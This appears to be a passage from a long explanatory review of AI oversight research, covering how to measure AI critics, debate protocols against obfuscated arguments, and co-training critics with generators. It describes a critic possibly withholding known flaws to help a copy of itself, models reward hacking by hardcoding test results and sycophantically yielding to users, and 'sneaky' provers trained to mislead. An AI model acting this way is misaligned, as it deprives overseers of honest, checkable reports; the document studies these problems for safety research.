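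|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 15% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight samples are therefore a poor test of whether a critic can ever report a flaw. Even 100 samples can't prove that it never will, since a criticism with a 3% chance of appearing in each sample will be missing from all 100 about 5% of the time.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* used this method on the 110 programs with natural bugs and on 150 programs that passed all their tests.

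| Readings | Buggy programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One, on average | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| Eight by the same auditor | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Twenty by three families of models | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Eight by the same auditor, with an added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% |

Adding an instruction to look for what the visible tests did not check raised the auditor's coverage more than switching to a mix of models did. Both changes increased flags on correct programs by about the same amount. A critic's apparent blind spots can therefore depend heavily on how its developer words the request.

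Repeated readings brought diminishing returns, but the eighth still added 1.93 percentage points, more than the one-point limit set in advance for calling the curve flat. The figure comes from 17 buggy programs that were each flagged by only one of the eight readings. There was a one-in-eight chance that this reading was the last, so the eighth reading added an average of 17/8, or about two programs out of 110. Developers can count individual criticisms the same way. If many appear in only one sample, further samples will probably find more.

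A curve can flatten before a critic has found everything it can. One auditor in the study gained only 0.23 points from its eighth reading, but it ran at temperature 0, which removes most of a model's randomness. Its verdict varied on just three of the 110 buggy programs, so the later readings mostly repeated the first.

Three families of models never flagged 57 of the buggy programs. Adding more models caught some of these, but 32 were still unflagged after 40 readings by six families. Some of the 57 may not be fair tests of a critic. Two model raters judged that for 44 of them, the written task did not specify what the program should do in the case where it failed. One of those raters had also run the study, and no person checked the ratings.

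The study counts a program as caught if the auditor raises any objection serious enough to block it, even if the objection has nothing to do with the bug. A rough correction is possible. Suppose irrelevant objections are as common on buggy programs as objections are on correct ones, and arise independently of whether the auditor spots the bug. If the auditor flags a share $r$ of buggy programs and $f$ of correct ones, the share in which it found the bug is

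$$1 - \frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

This gives 17% for eight readings by one auditor, 19% for the three families, and 38% with the added instruction. On these assumptions, most of the apparent gain from combining three families came from extra objections, while the instruction did help the auditor find more bugs. The assumptions may be wrong, but they show why a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

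### Raising precision by deleting criticisms

Developers can make a critic look better by removing the criticisms it is least sure of. Suppose an output has 24 flaws and the critic makes 20 criticisms, 12 of them true. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 50%. The developer deletes eight doubtful criticisms, five false and three true. Precision rises to 75%, but recall falls to 37.5%. Anyone who sees only the precision figure will think the critic has improved.

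Kwon points out that deleting criticisms raises precision whenever the deletion rule removes false ones more often than true ones, and that the published error rate then covers only the remaining criticisms. In Kwon's own system, requiring different families of models to agree lowered the error rate but cut the number of findings from eight to six. This was a single observation, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. Kwon's remedy is to keep the deleted criticisms and treat a review as unfinished until someone or something has checked them.

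An agreement rule also removes the flaws that only one reviewer can see, which are the main reason for having a second reviewer. It makes the overlap estimate useless too. In the earlier example, only the six shared flaws would remain, so each reviewer would appear to have found the same six, and the formula would give an estimated total of six, with none unseen.

Developers can also delete too much because they overestimate the number of false alarms. In a test on scientific results, the auditor in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* flagged 12 of 74 supposedly fault-free reports. A check of each flag found that eight described real defects, introduced by accident when the test was built.

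### Measuring again after training

A critic's recall on the original generator's outputs soon goes out of date, because training shifts the generator towards flaws that the critic misses. If a developer knows the recall $r_t$ for each type of flaw $t$, and the new share $w_t$ of flaws that belong to that type, the new average is

$$\sum_t w_t\, r_t$$

But the developer has to find those new shares without relying on the critic. The critic's recall within a type can also fall, since training may favour the security holes that are hardest to spot over the obvious ones. For both reasons, the developer needs a new test on the trained generator's outputs.

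The most informative outputs to check are the ones the critic did not flag. In the first worked example on generators, the critic flagged only 1.7% of outputs after training, although about 13% had flaws. If experts examined 200 unflagged outputs, they would find flaws in about 23, almost all of the type that the critic usually misses. Checking flagged outputs would show only that the critic's criticisms were true.

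The experts who do this checking will also miss some flaws. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which concerns how to measure the time AI saves, notes that an audit that misses the same share of defects in two groups makes the difference between them look smaller but can't create one. An audit that catches some kinds of defect better than others can make a difference appear where none exists. If the experts missed half of every type of flaw, they would still measure the generator's proportional improvement correctly. If they shared the critic's weakness, they would greatly overestimate the improvement. A developer should therefore choose experts who did not help train the critic and who know about different kinds of flaws.

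## What if a model senses a flaw but cannot point to it?

A critic can detect that something is wrong without reporting the flaw. For example, it may rate a flawed summary below a sound one, then write only false or trivial criticisms of the flawed one. Saunders and colleagues found signs of this problem in 2022, when their models were better at picking out flawed summaries than at explaining the flaws. Debate has a related problem when both debaters know that a long argument fails but not where. Newer debate protocols let a debater in that position win by expressing doubt, but they also reject some sound arguments.

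### Three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to write an answer (generation), to tell whether an answer is flawed (discrimination) and to state a flaw in words that a person accepts (criticism). They measured each ability by the quality of the answers it produces:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
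- **Criticism:** the model writes two answers and a criticism of each. A person judges whether each criticism is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less damaging criticism wins.

One measure of quality was how often people preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the same model. Choosing at random scores 50%. Even a perfect chooser scores only 75% if the single answer is one of the original two, because half the time it picks that same answer, which counts as half a win, and the rest of the time it wins outright.

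Suppose choosing by discrimination scores 65% and choosing by criticism scores 58% (the numbers are invented). The 7-point gap represents flaws that affect the model's choice but that it fails to explain to a person. If criticism scored below 50%, training on critic-assisted ratings would probably make the generator worse.

### Results by task

Besides summaries, the researchers used four artificial tasks on which a program could check both answers and criticisms.

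| Task | What a criticism can name | Discrimination compared with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising part of a text | Any flaw | Better |
| 3-SAT (choosing true or false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses) | An unsatisfied clause | Better |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Worse |
| Sorting words alphabetically | A missing, extra or misplaced word | Worse |
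| RACE (reading-comprehension questions) | A wrong answer and the right one | Worse |

Both ways of choosing beat a single answer, except where the model couldn't do the task at all. The gap between discrimination and criticism showed no consistent trend as models became more capable. It stayed about the same on summaries and may have narrowed on most of the artificial tasks, but it widened on RACE.

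Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative results arise because the criticisms are reliably checked and the discriminator's choice isn't. If so, the results probably don't mean that models can explain more than they detect. Suppose a model has produced one right sum and one wrong one and can't distinguish them. It guesses that a certain digit is wrong in each. The checking program rejects the false guess and accepts the true one, so choosing by criticism finds the right sum. The discriminator is equally uncertain, but its guess isn't checked. A human rater can provide the same advantage by checking a doubtful criticism.

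On summaries, letting people judge eight criticisms of each answer also worked better than showing them only the one the model ranked highest, which worked better than showing them one unselected criticism. Even with eight, criticism seemed to fall short of discrimination.

In another test, with no human check, the model had to tell which of two summaries was honest and which was deliberately misleading. One method used the model's direct estimate of whether each summary was flawed. The other had the model write several criticisms of each summary and used the highest helpfulness score it gave to any of them. The second method improved as the model wrote more criticisms, but it never matched the first and seemed to level off below it. The researchers caution that the helpfulness score may have favoured nitpicks over severe flaws, which would make the criticisms look less informative than they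 were.

### Larger models as their own critics

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. People found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in over 30% of the best model's. Some of that rise may come from people missing subtler flaws, since contractors often missed flaws when they worked alone.

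Larger models were better at self-criticism, but the gap between discrimination and criticism on summaries didn't shrink, presumably because the models also detected more flaws. A developer who saw only the improvement in criticism could wrongly conclude that the model was leaving fewer detected flaws unexplained.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* allows a rough comparison with 2026 models, although it wasn't designed to measure this gap. Each critic decided whether it agreed with an answer before writing its argument, so its decision measures discrimination. The judge's accuracy after reading the argument shows how much of that ability the critic conveyed. In the three pairings where debate helped, including one with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, the judge's score was close to the critic's (see the section on debate).

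That suggests these critics stated most of what they knew about the flaws, but the conditions favoured this result. The judge could see which side the critic took and could have copied its verdict. The tasks also gave critics something definite to point to, such as an input on which a program fails. A critic of a research plan or a long summary may have much more trouble turning a correct suspicion into a checkable claim.

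### Why a model might leave a flaw unstated

Some causes of the gap are harmless. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might detect a contractor's writing style and infer that this person's summaries tend to have more flaws. Their models learned from many contractors, so a model's own summaries might also carry traces of different styles.

Suppose that 60% of summaries in a careless style have a flaw, compared with 20% of those in a careful style. In a pair with one of each, only the careless one is flawed 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8), and only the careful one is flawed 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2). A discriminator that always picks the careful style is therefore right in 86% of the cases where just one summary is flawed, even if it detects no particular flaw. A rater could learn from it only that the other summary looks careless.

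Other knowledge is about the output itself but hard to put into words. People can easily tell a cat from a dog in a photograph but struggle to explain why a particular cat is not a dog. A model might similarly judge that a proof looks wrong because it resembles many failed proofs, without finding the bad step.

Training can also teach a critic to leave out flaws that it could describe. For example, the critic described in an earlier section loses reward whenever it makes a criticism that isn't on a list of flaws, even though the list is incomplete. Such a critic may still use an unlisted flaw when it judges the whole output, but it learns not to mention the flaw, even without intending to hide it.

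The most worrying possibility is that a critic withholds flaws it detects to serve some goal of its own, such as helping a copy of itself get a high rating. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its models knew about some problems "that they can't or don't articulate", and that this matters particularly for supervising models that might mislead people or hide information. The experiment didn't show that its critics were withholding flaws for such a reason, and a gap in the scores looks the same whether a critic can't explain a flaw or has learned not to.

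A developer could rule out some of the harmless explanations, such as a reaction to style, by testing the critic on pairs of outputs that are identical except for one planted flaw. If the critic rates the flawed version lower but doesn't report the flaw, the developer could train it on a few reports of similar flaws. If it then quickly starts to report such flaws in new outputs, it probably already had most of the necessary knowledge. The developer still wouldn't know why it hadn't reported such flaws before.

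A discriminator trained on people's labels won't learn about a flaw that people always miss, such as the undiscovered security vulnerability in the earlier example. But a person may still be able to confirm the flaw once a critic describes it. This is a reason to keep explanations, even though it might seem simpler to train the generator on the discriminator's scores alone.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

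In the prime-counting game from an earlier section, Bob could always tell which half of the range contained Alice's mistake. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported experiments in which people debated physics questions and the honest debater often couldn't locate the mistake. A dishonest debater could build a long argument for a wrong answer, and both debaters would know the argument was wrong without knowing which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

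Their simplest illustration is the question of whether RSA-2048, a very large number, has prime factors other than itself. A fast test shows that it does, but nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and makes two claims, that no factor is below $X$ and that none is above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without doing much of the work of factoring the number. If the debate moves to one of the two ranges, the dishonest debater splits it in the same way.

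Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than running the test. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and implies their answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has either reached a claim that happens to be true or collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

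Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be sound, and each step taken alone is 99% likely to be sound. The chance that the whole argument is sound depends on how much the errors tend to occur together.

| How errors occur | Chance that a given step is sound | Chance that all 100 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is always faulty | 99% | 0% |
| Each step fails independently | 99% | 37% |
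| Either every step is faulty or none is | 99% | 99% |

In every row, a judge who considers the steps one at a time sees a 99% chance that each step is correct. In the first row, the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but has only a 1% chance of picking the faulty step. If each debate examines one step chosen at random, about 300 debates are needed for a 95% chance of finding the error.

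The judge can't just side with whoever says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In the physics debates, some honest arguments had reached around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

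A patient judge could read every step of a 100-step argument, but realistic arguments may be far longer, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. A model may reach an answer by a short route that only another model can follow, while a version people can check has too many steps for the model to write out. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano think human experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check.

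They concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw. Such a search works on short arguments, and on robust ones that reach a false conclusion only if many of their steps are wrong.

### Assigning probabilities instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. In simplified form, the debate works as follows:

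1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the original claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover can bet that the estimator's previous probability was too high or too low. It gains if the new probabilities imply a shift in that direction, and loses if they imply the opposite.
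5. The prover picks a subclaim to examine next, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover wins or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from that judgement.

The estimator receives the opposite of the prover's reward in these rounds, so it does best when the prover can't find a mistake in its probabilities.

The first row of the table above shows why this helps. The estimator can say that exactly one of the 100 steps is faulty, which gives each step a probability of 99% and the conclusion a probability of 0%. To profit, the prover has to find a step where 99% is wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose it picks a step and bets that the probability is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is sound and loses 0.99 if the step is faulty, so its average gain is

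$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

The prover can't gain from an error that it can't find either. The estimator has used the information that the conclusion is false without locating the flaw, which an ordinary critic can't do. Saunders and colleagues' discriminator can do this too, but the prover and eventually a person can test the estimator's probabilities.

### What the theorem assumes

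Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low without needing much more computation than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can earn a positive average reward against any estimator if it can answer all the subclaims and split the question in a stable way.

A split is stable if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$. The split is $\rho$-stable if, however those changes occur together,

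$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means the argument is robust. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works, when two-thirds of them do. For the claim to be false, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the errors fall on a random quarter of the favourable studies, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so $\rho$ is 4.

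By the same definition, an argument that needs all 100 of its steps has a $\rho$ of 100. Each step can have a 1% chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certain to fail, as in the first row of the table.

An honest prover needs stability because the estimator can use the same probabilities against a sound argument. It can give each of the 100 true steps 99% and the true conclusion 0%. Each step probability is off by only one point, so the prover gains very little by challenging any of them. The protocol can't distinguish a sound but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, and rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness rather than safety, because even without stability, a dishonest prover can't profit on average.

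The method therefore suits some subjects better than others. Conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence can be stable, but a mathematical proof can fail at a single step. The researchers suggest that debaters might have to give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. For software, the prover would need to supply overlapping tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any single test.

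The theorem also doesn't provide a practical training method. It shows that a good estimator exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing it requires the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a long argument would have to be split into a few subclaims at a time.

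An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. The definition above comes from the July 2026 revision, which corrects the error.

### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol in which one debater can object that the other's argument is fragile. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. She loses if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. He can instead pick a subclaim to examine further.

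Suppose Alice claims that a modelling assumption is justified because most published papers support it. If she says that two-thirds of them do and the truth is at most half, at least a sixth of all the papers don't support it as she says. Bob picks at random from the papers she listed as supportive and finds a false one with probability

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Ten repetitions would expose her about 94% of the time, and Bob doesn't need to know in advance which papers are the problem. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false one would overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can then object that the argument is too fragile.

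When the subclaims need splitting again, Bob's chance of catching a lie falls to about $1/\rho^d$ after $d$ levels. Splitting each claim into 99 subclaims at each of three levels produces 970,299 final claims. If $\rho$ is 4, a single debate still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one.

The new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does. Li and colleagues show that honest play is each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does.

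They also prove that a protocol that can only ask for human judgements, and can't exploit any structure in them, needs on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to find a flawed claim, so no protocol of this kind can do much better on fragile arguments. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, the number of checks would still be on the order of 100. These protocols solve the problem of obfuscated arguments mainly by excluding fragile ones, so a developer who needs to judge an honest but fragile argument has to check it in some other way.

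### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and debated answers to questions about long passages. Larger models, including GPT-5-mini, judged the debates in place of a human.

Guan and Hou report that the protocol consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. Either the provers learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates settled into exchanges with no useful information. They argue that the models' size was not the only cause, and that ordinary training may not find a strategy that is optimal in the game. This concern is reasonable because the theorem proves only that a good estimator exists.

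However, the experiment is a weak test of the theorem. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts, rather than giving it the opposite of the prover's reward. Its training minimised the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). The models also had trouble following the rules. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, which made its average error look smaller than it was. A model that can't reliably state a probability is unlikely to find the careful strategy that the theorem describes, so the experiment's failure is little evidence of how larger models would do.

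## Can training the critic and the generator together close the gaps?

Training the two models together can close some of the gaps. When the generator moves towards flaws that the critic misses, further training can teach the critic to detect them, and experiments with biographies, code and music have all found some benefit. But the critic must be trained against an outside standard, such as an encyclopedia, a test or a collection of real examples, and co-training can't remove flaws that the standard misses. If the standard is a person's judgement, co-training may also teach the critic to exploit that person's mistakes.

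### Passing every criterion by passing the worst one

*RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the most direct test of the idea. It addresses the problem that a good output has to meet many criteria at once. For example, every fact in a biography should be true, and a program should handle every valid input. Checking every fact takes a lot of work, and nobody can list every input.

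Let $R(q,x,c)$ be 1 if output $x$ meets criterion $c$ for task $q$, and 0 if it doesn't. An output is correct if it meets all the criteria, and because each value is 0 or 1,

$$\prod_c R(q,x,c) = \min_c R(q,x,c)$$

One failed criterion makes both sides 0. A developer therefore needs to check only the criterion that the output is most likely to fail, and RLAC trains a critic to propose it. If $\pi_g$ is the generator and $\pi_c$ the critic, the objective is

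$$\max_{\pi_g}\,\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_g(q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_c(q,x)}\big[R(q,x,c)\big]$$

Training adjusts the generator to raise this average and the critic to lower it. The objective has the same structure as the formula $\exists x\,\forall y$ from the first section, with a trained critic in place of "every criticism".

### One biography, step by step

The critic's instructions in *RLAC* include a sample paragraph about Albert Einstein. If the generator had written it, a round of training would go like this:

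1. The generator writes ten biographies of Einstein, one of which gives his birthplace as New York City.
2. The critic picks the sentence it considers most clearly wrong, explains why, and states the false claim in at most eight words.
3. The validator checks that the sentence really makes this claim, so the critic can't earn a reward by inventing an error. It then looks the claim up in Wikipedia.
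4. The claim is false, so the biography gets 0 and the critic gets 1. If the claim had been true, the rewards would have been the other way round.
5. Training makes the generator more likely to write biographies like those that passed and less likely to write ones like those that failed. It updates the critic in the same way, using four criticisms of each biography.

The critic can win by naming a single error, so it loses nothing by ignoring the others. The sample paragraph also credits Einstein with discovering the photoelectric effect, when his Nobel Prize was for discovering the law that governs it. The critic could ignore this mistake and make four differently worded complaints about New York, and all four would count as successes.

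A critic that always found a false claim when there was one would at first leave the generator with no successful examples to learn from. Before training, the larger of the two generators tested made about 12 false claims in each eight-sentence biography, so every biography would get a reward of 0. A critic that picked facts at random would give each biography an average reward equal to the share of its facts that were true. RLAC's critic started out weak, and the generator's factual precision briefly fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before both models improved.

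### Fewer checks, similar accuracy

The generator in the main biography test was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The test covered 50 people whose biographies the model had not written during training.

| Training method | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Precision | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
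| Checking every fact | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed far fewer checks because it tested only four claims per biography. Its total number of checks matches 16 rounds with 120 people, ten biographies per person and four criticisms per biography. RLAC reduced the number of checks 4.4-fold for four-sentence biographies and 5.7-fold for eight-sentence ones, because longer biographies contain more facts to check. These counts don't include the compute used to run and train the critic.

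The gain in precision is less impressive. Compared with checking every fact, RLAC produced about 0.8 fewer false facts per biography, but also about 0.8 fewer true ones. FactScore was both the validator in training and the final test, so measured precision would also have risen if the generator had learned to write false claims that FactScore accepts.

The code experiments used separate benchmarks for the final test, where the gains were smaller. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model across several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6 with RLAC and to 55.9 with training that used a fixed set of tests. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with about 7.86 million for the fixed-set method.

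### Does the critic have to keep learning?

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the generator solved 153 (93.3%) with a co-trained critic and 151 (92.1%) with a frozen one. It had solved 150 before training. The two-problem difference between the co-trained and frozen critics could easily be due to chance.

The critics' results are more informative. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator barely improved, so bug fixes explain little of the frozen critic's decline. Instead, the generator simplified its programs, and the frozen critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones. Since the frozen critic's parameters couldn't change, its tests presumably became repetitive because the programs had become more alike.

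A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, provided the equivalent comparison for eight-sentence biographies.

| Critic | True facts | False facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Co-trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

Training with the frozen critic gave slightly higher precision because the generator wrote less. *RLAC* treats this gain as superficial, but whether that is fair depends on how harmful errors are. The co-trained version adds 3.81 true facts and 1.07 false ones, so it is better unless a false fact does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a true one does good. Editors of a medical reference might well prefer the lower error rate of the shorter biographies.

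There is clearer evidence that the frozen critic had stopped working. By the end of training, about 81% of the claims it flagged were true. In the final test, 82.5% of the generator's facts were true, so the critic was doing little better than picking facts at random. About 60% of the claims the co-trained critic flagged were true, so it found errors roughly twice as often as random picking would have. These comparisons are rough because the critics' figures come from training and the precision figures come from the final test.

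### What the guarantee requires

Solving the min-max problem gives a fully correct generator only if the critic can propose every criterion that matters and the validator is always right. If the critic can propose only some of those criteria, the generator learns to meet only those.

Co-training, like any reinforcement learning, can strengthen a criticism that the critic rarely makes, but not one that it never makes. RLAC's critic makes 4,800 criticisms in a round, so one that it makes with a one-in-1,000 chance will come up about five times if every biography has the flaw. If only a few biographies have the flaw, the critic may not mention it for many rounds.

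The validator's errors matter in a different way. Suppose it gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whether or not the output meets the criterion. The expected reward becomes

$$(1-e)R + e(1-R) = e + (1-2e)R$$

A validator error rate of 10% shrinks the difference in average score between good and bad outputs by a fifth, which slows learning, but good outputs still score higher. At 50% the difference disappears. Training with random labels in place of the validator's verdicts left precision at 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. This confirms that training needs a working validator but doesn't show how accurate the validator has to be.

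Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because training can exploit them. In the code experiments, the critic proposed an input and the validator compared the generator's result with that of a reference program. *RLAC* used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct both to write the reference programs and as one of the generators. If both programs mishandle an empty list in the same way, their results match and the validator misses the bug, even if the critic proposes the right test. The researchers kept only reference programs that did very well on the dataset's tests, but some of those tests were wrong.

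### Cycling, forgetting and narrowing

Even with a capable critic and an accurate validator, training may never reach the solution. Generative adversarial networks have the same difficulty. Their two networks can cycle, each adapting to the other without lasting improvement. The discriminator can also lose its ability to detect a kind of fake that no longer appears in its training data, and the generator can narrow its output through mode dropping.

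Forgetting can cause cycling in critic training. Suppose a sound output earns 1, while an output with flaw A or flaw B looks better and earns 1.3 if the critic misses the flaw and 0 if the critic catches it. At first, the critic catches A 90% of the time and B 5%. After retraining on outputs whose only flaw is B, it catches B 90% of the time and A 5%.

| Critic in use | A earns | B earns | Sound output earns | Generator moves towards |
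|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old critic | 0.13 | 1.24 | 1 | B |
| Retrained critic | 1.24 | 0.13 | 1 | A |
| One of the two at random | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | Sound outputs |

If each new critic replaces the last, the generator can alternate between A and B forever. Choosing between the two critics at random catches each flaw 47.5% of the time, often enough to make sound outputs the generator's best choice. Old critics can still be useful, then, after the generator has learned to beat each one individually. They don't help with a third flaw that neither critic reports, which would still earn 1.3.

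### Remembering old exploits

Another way to prevent forgetting is to save the generator's old outputs and keep training the critic on them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with two models, called the Hacker and the Auditor. The Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model without being detected by the Auditor. The Auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good. Its positive examples are responses that people preferred.

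The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a generator on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate and $\gamma$ sets how severely doubts reduce the reward. In one test the Auditor gave genuine responses an average of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, responses with those estimates would keep 79% and 4% of their reward.

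The table shows how often one model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave in to users who disputed a correct answer (sycophancy) and how often it cheated on programming tests, for example by hardcoding the expected results.

| Training | Sycophancy | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
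| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The Auditor worked best, though the generator still cheated on code almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model on the same Hacker's outputs helped less, so the Auditor's benefit didn't come only from new training data. The Auditor was frozen while the generator trained, so the experiment supports preparing a critic against a strong adversary but doesn't show how long that critic would stay effective if the generator were trained more heavily.

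Increasing the Auditor's store of old exploits from 250 to 1,000 reduced sycophancy from 40.7% to 36.4% and cheating from 25.0% to 18.4%. Doubling the store to 2,000 made almost no further difference. To reduce oscillation, Beigi and colleagues also trained the Hacker against a slowly changing average of recent Auditors. Letting that average change faster raised cheating modestly, to 21.5%.

Averaging several reward models (an ensemble) helped much less than the Auditor, probably because reward models trained on the same preferences share many mistakes. Beigi and colleagues give this explanation for the weakness of a related method, which looks for exploits in responses that reward models disagree on. That method misses exploits that all the models score highly.

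The Auditor also had gaps. Auditors trained only on sycophancy or only on overlong answers were close to guessing at telling code exploits from genuine programs. They scored 0.58 and 0.55 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an Auditor trained on code scored 0.84. A developer therefore has to anticipate the main kinds of exploit, much as someone who plants flaws has to anticipate the main kinds of flaw.

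### Rewarding variety

Diversity rewards directly target the narrowing of a generator's outputs. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that plays chords to accompany a live melody. When rewarded mainly for harmony, the model learned to repeat a few safe chords. One musician complained that it kept offering the same two chords.

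The researchers added a discriminator that learned to tell the model's chord sequences from real ones, and rewarded the model for sequences that looked real. To stop the discriminator from becoming too strong for the model to learn from, they updated it only when the model's recent reward for realism was above a threshold. After this training, the model's chords were more varied and still fitted the melody. Twelve experienced musicians rated the model significantly higher than an earlier system on how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. The two systems also differed in their training data, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

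In the simulations, which provide a cleaner comparison, Wu and colleagues trained one version without the discriminator but kept a bonus for randomness in the model's choices and a penalty for repeating a chord more than four times in a row. Its output still became less varied. A small bonus for randomness may therefore also fail to keep a critic's criticisms varied.

A discriminator that learns from annotators' lists will penalise a critic for true criticisms that the lists omit, a problem that matters less in music. Rewarding each distinct flaw that the validator confirms, as suggested earlier, would avoid this. RLAC doesn't include this reward, and none of these studies measured how many types of flaw a critic could report before and after co-training.

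### Making answers easier to check

An alternative is to train the generator to write outputs in which a weak critic can spot mistakes. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried this with primary-school maths problems. The generator, called a prover, earned rewards in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

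The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones written by provers from earlier rounds, so its training included their old tricks. Training aims for completeness, meaning the helpful prover always produces correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and soundness, meaning no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues proved that a certain equilibrium of the game exists exactly when both conditions hold. Their proof assumes that provers can produce any solution to any problem, which real models can't. Training also may not find the equilibrium.

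Over the rounds of training, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what made a solution clear to a small model also made it clear to people. The result also means that training a sneaky prover produces a model that gets better at misleading people.

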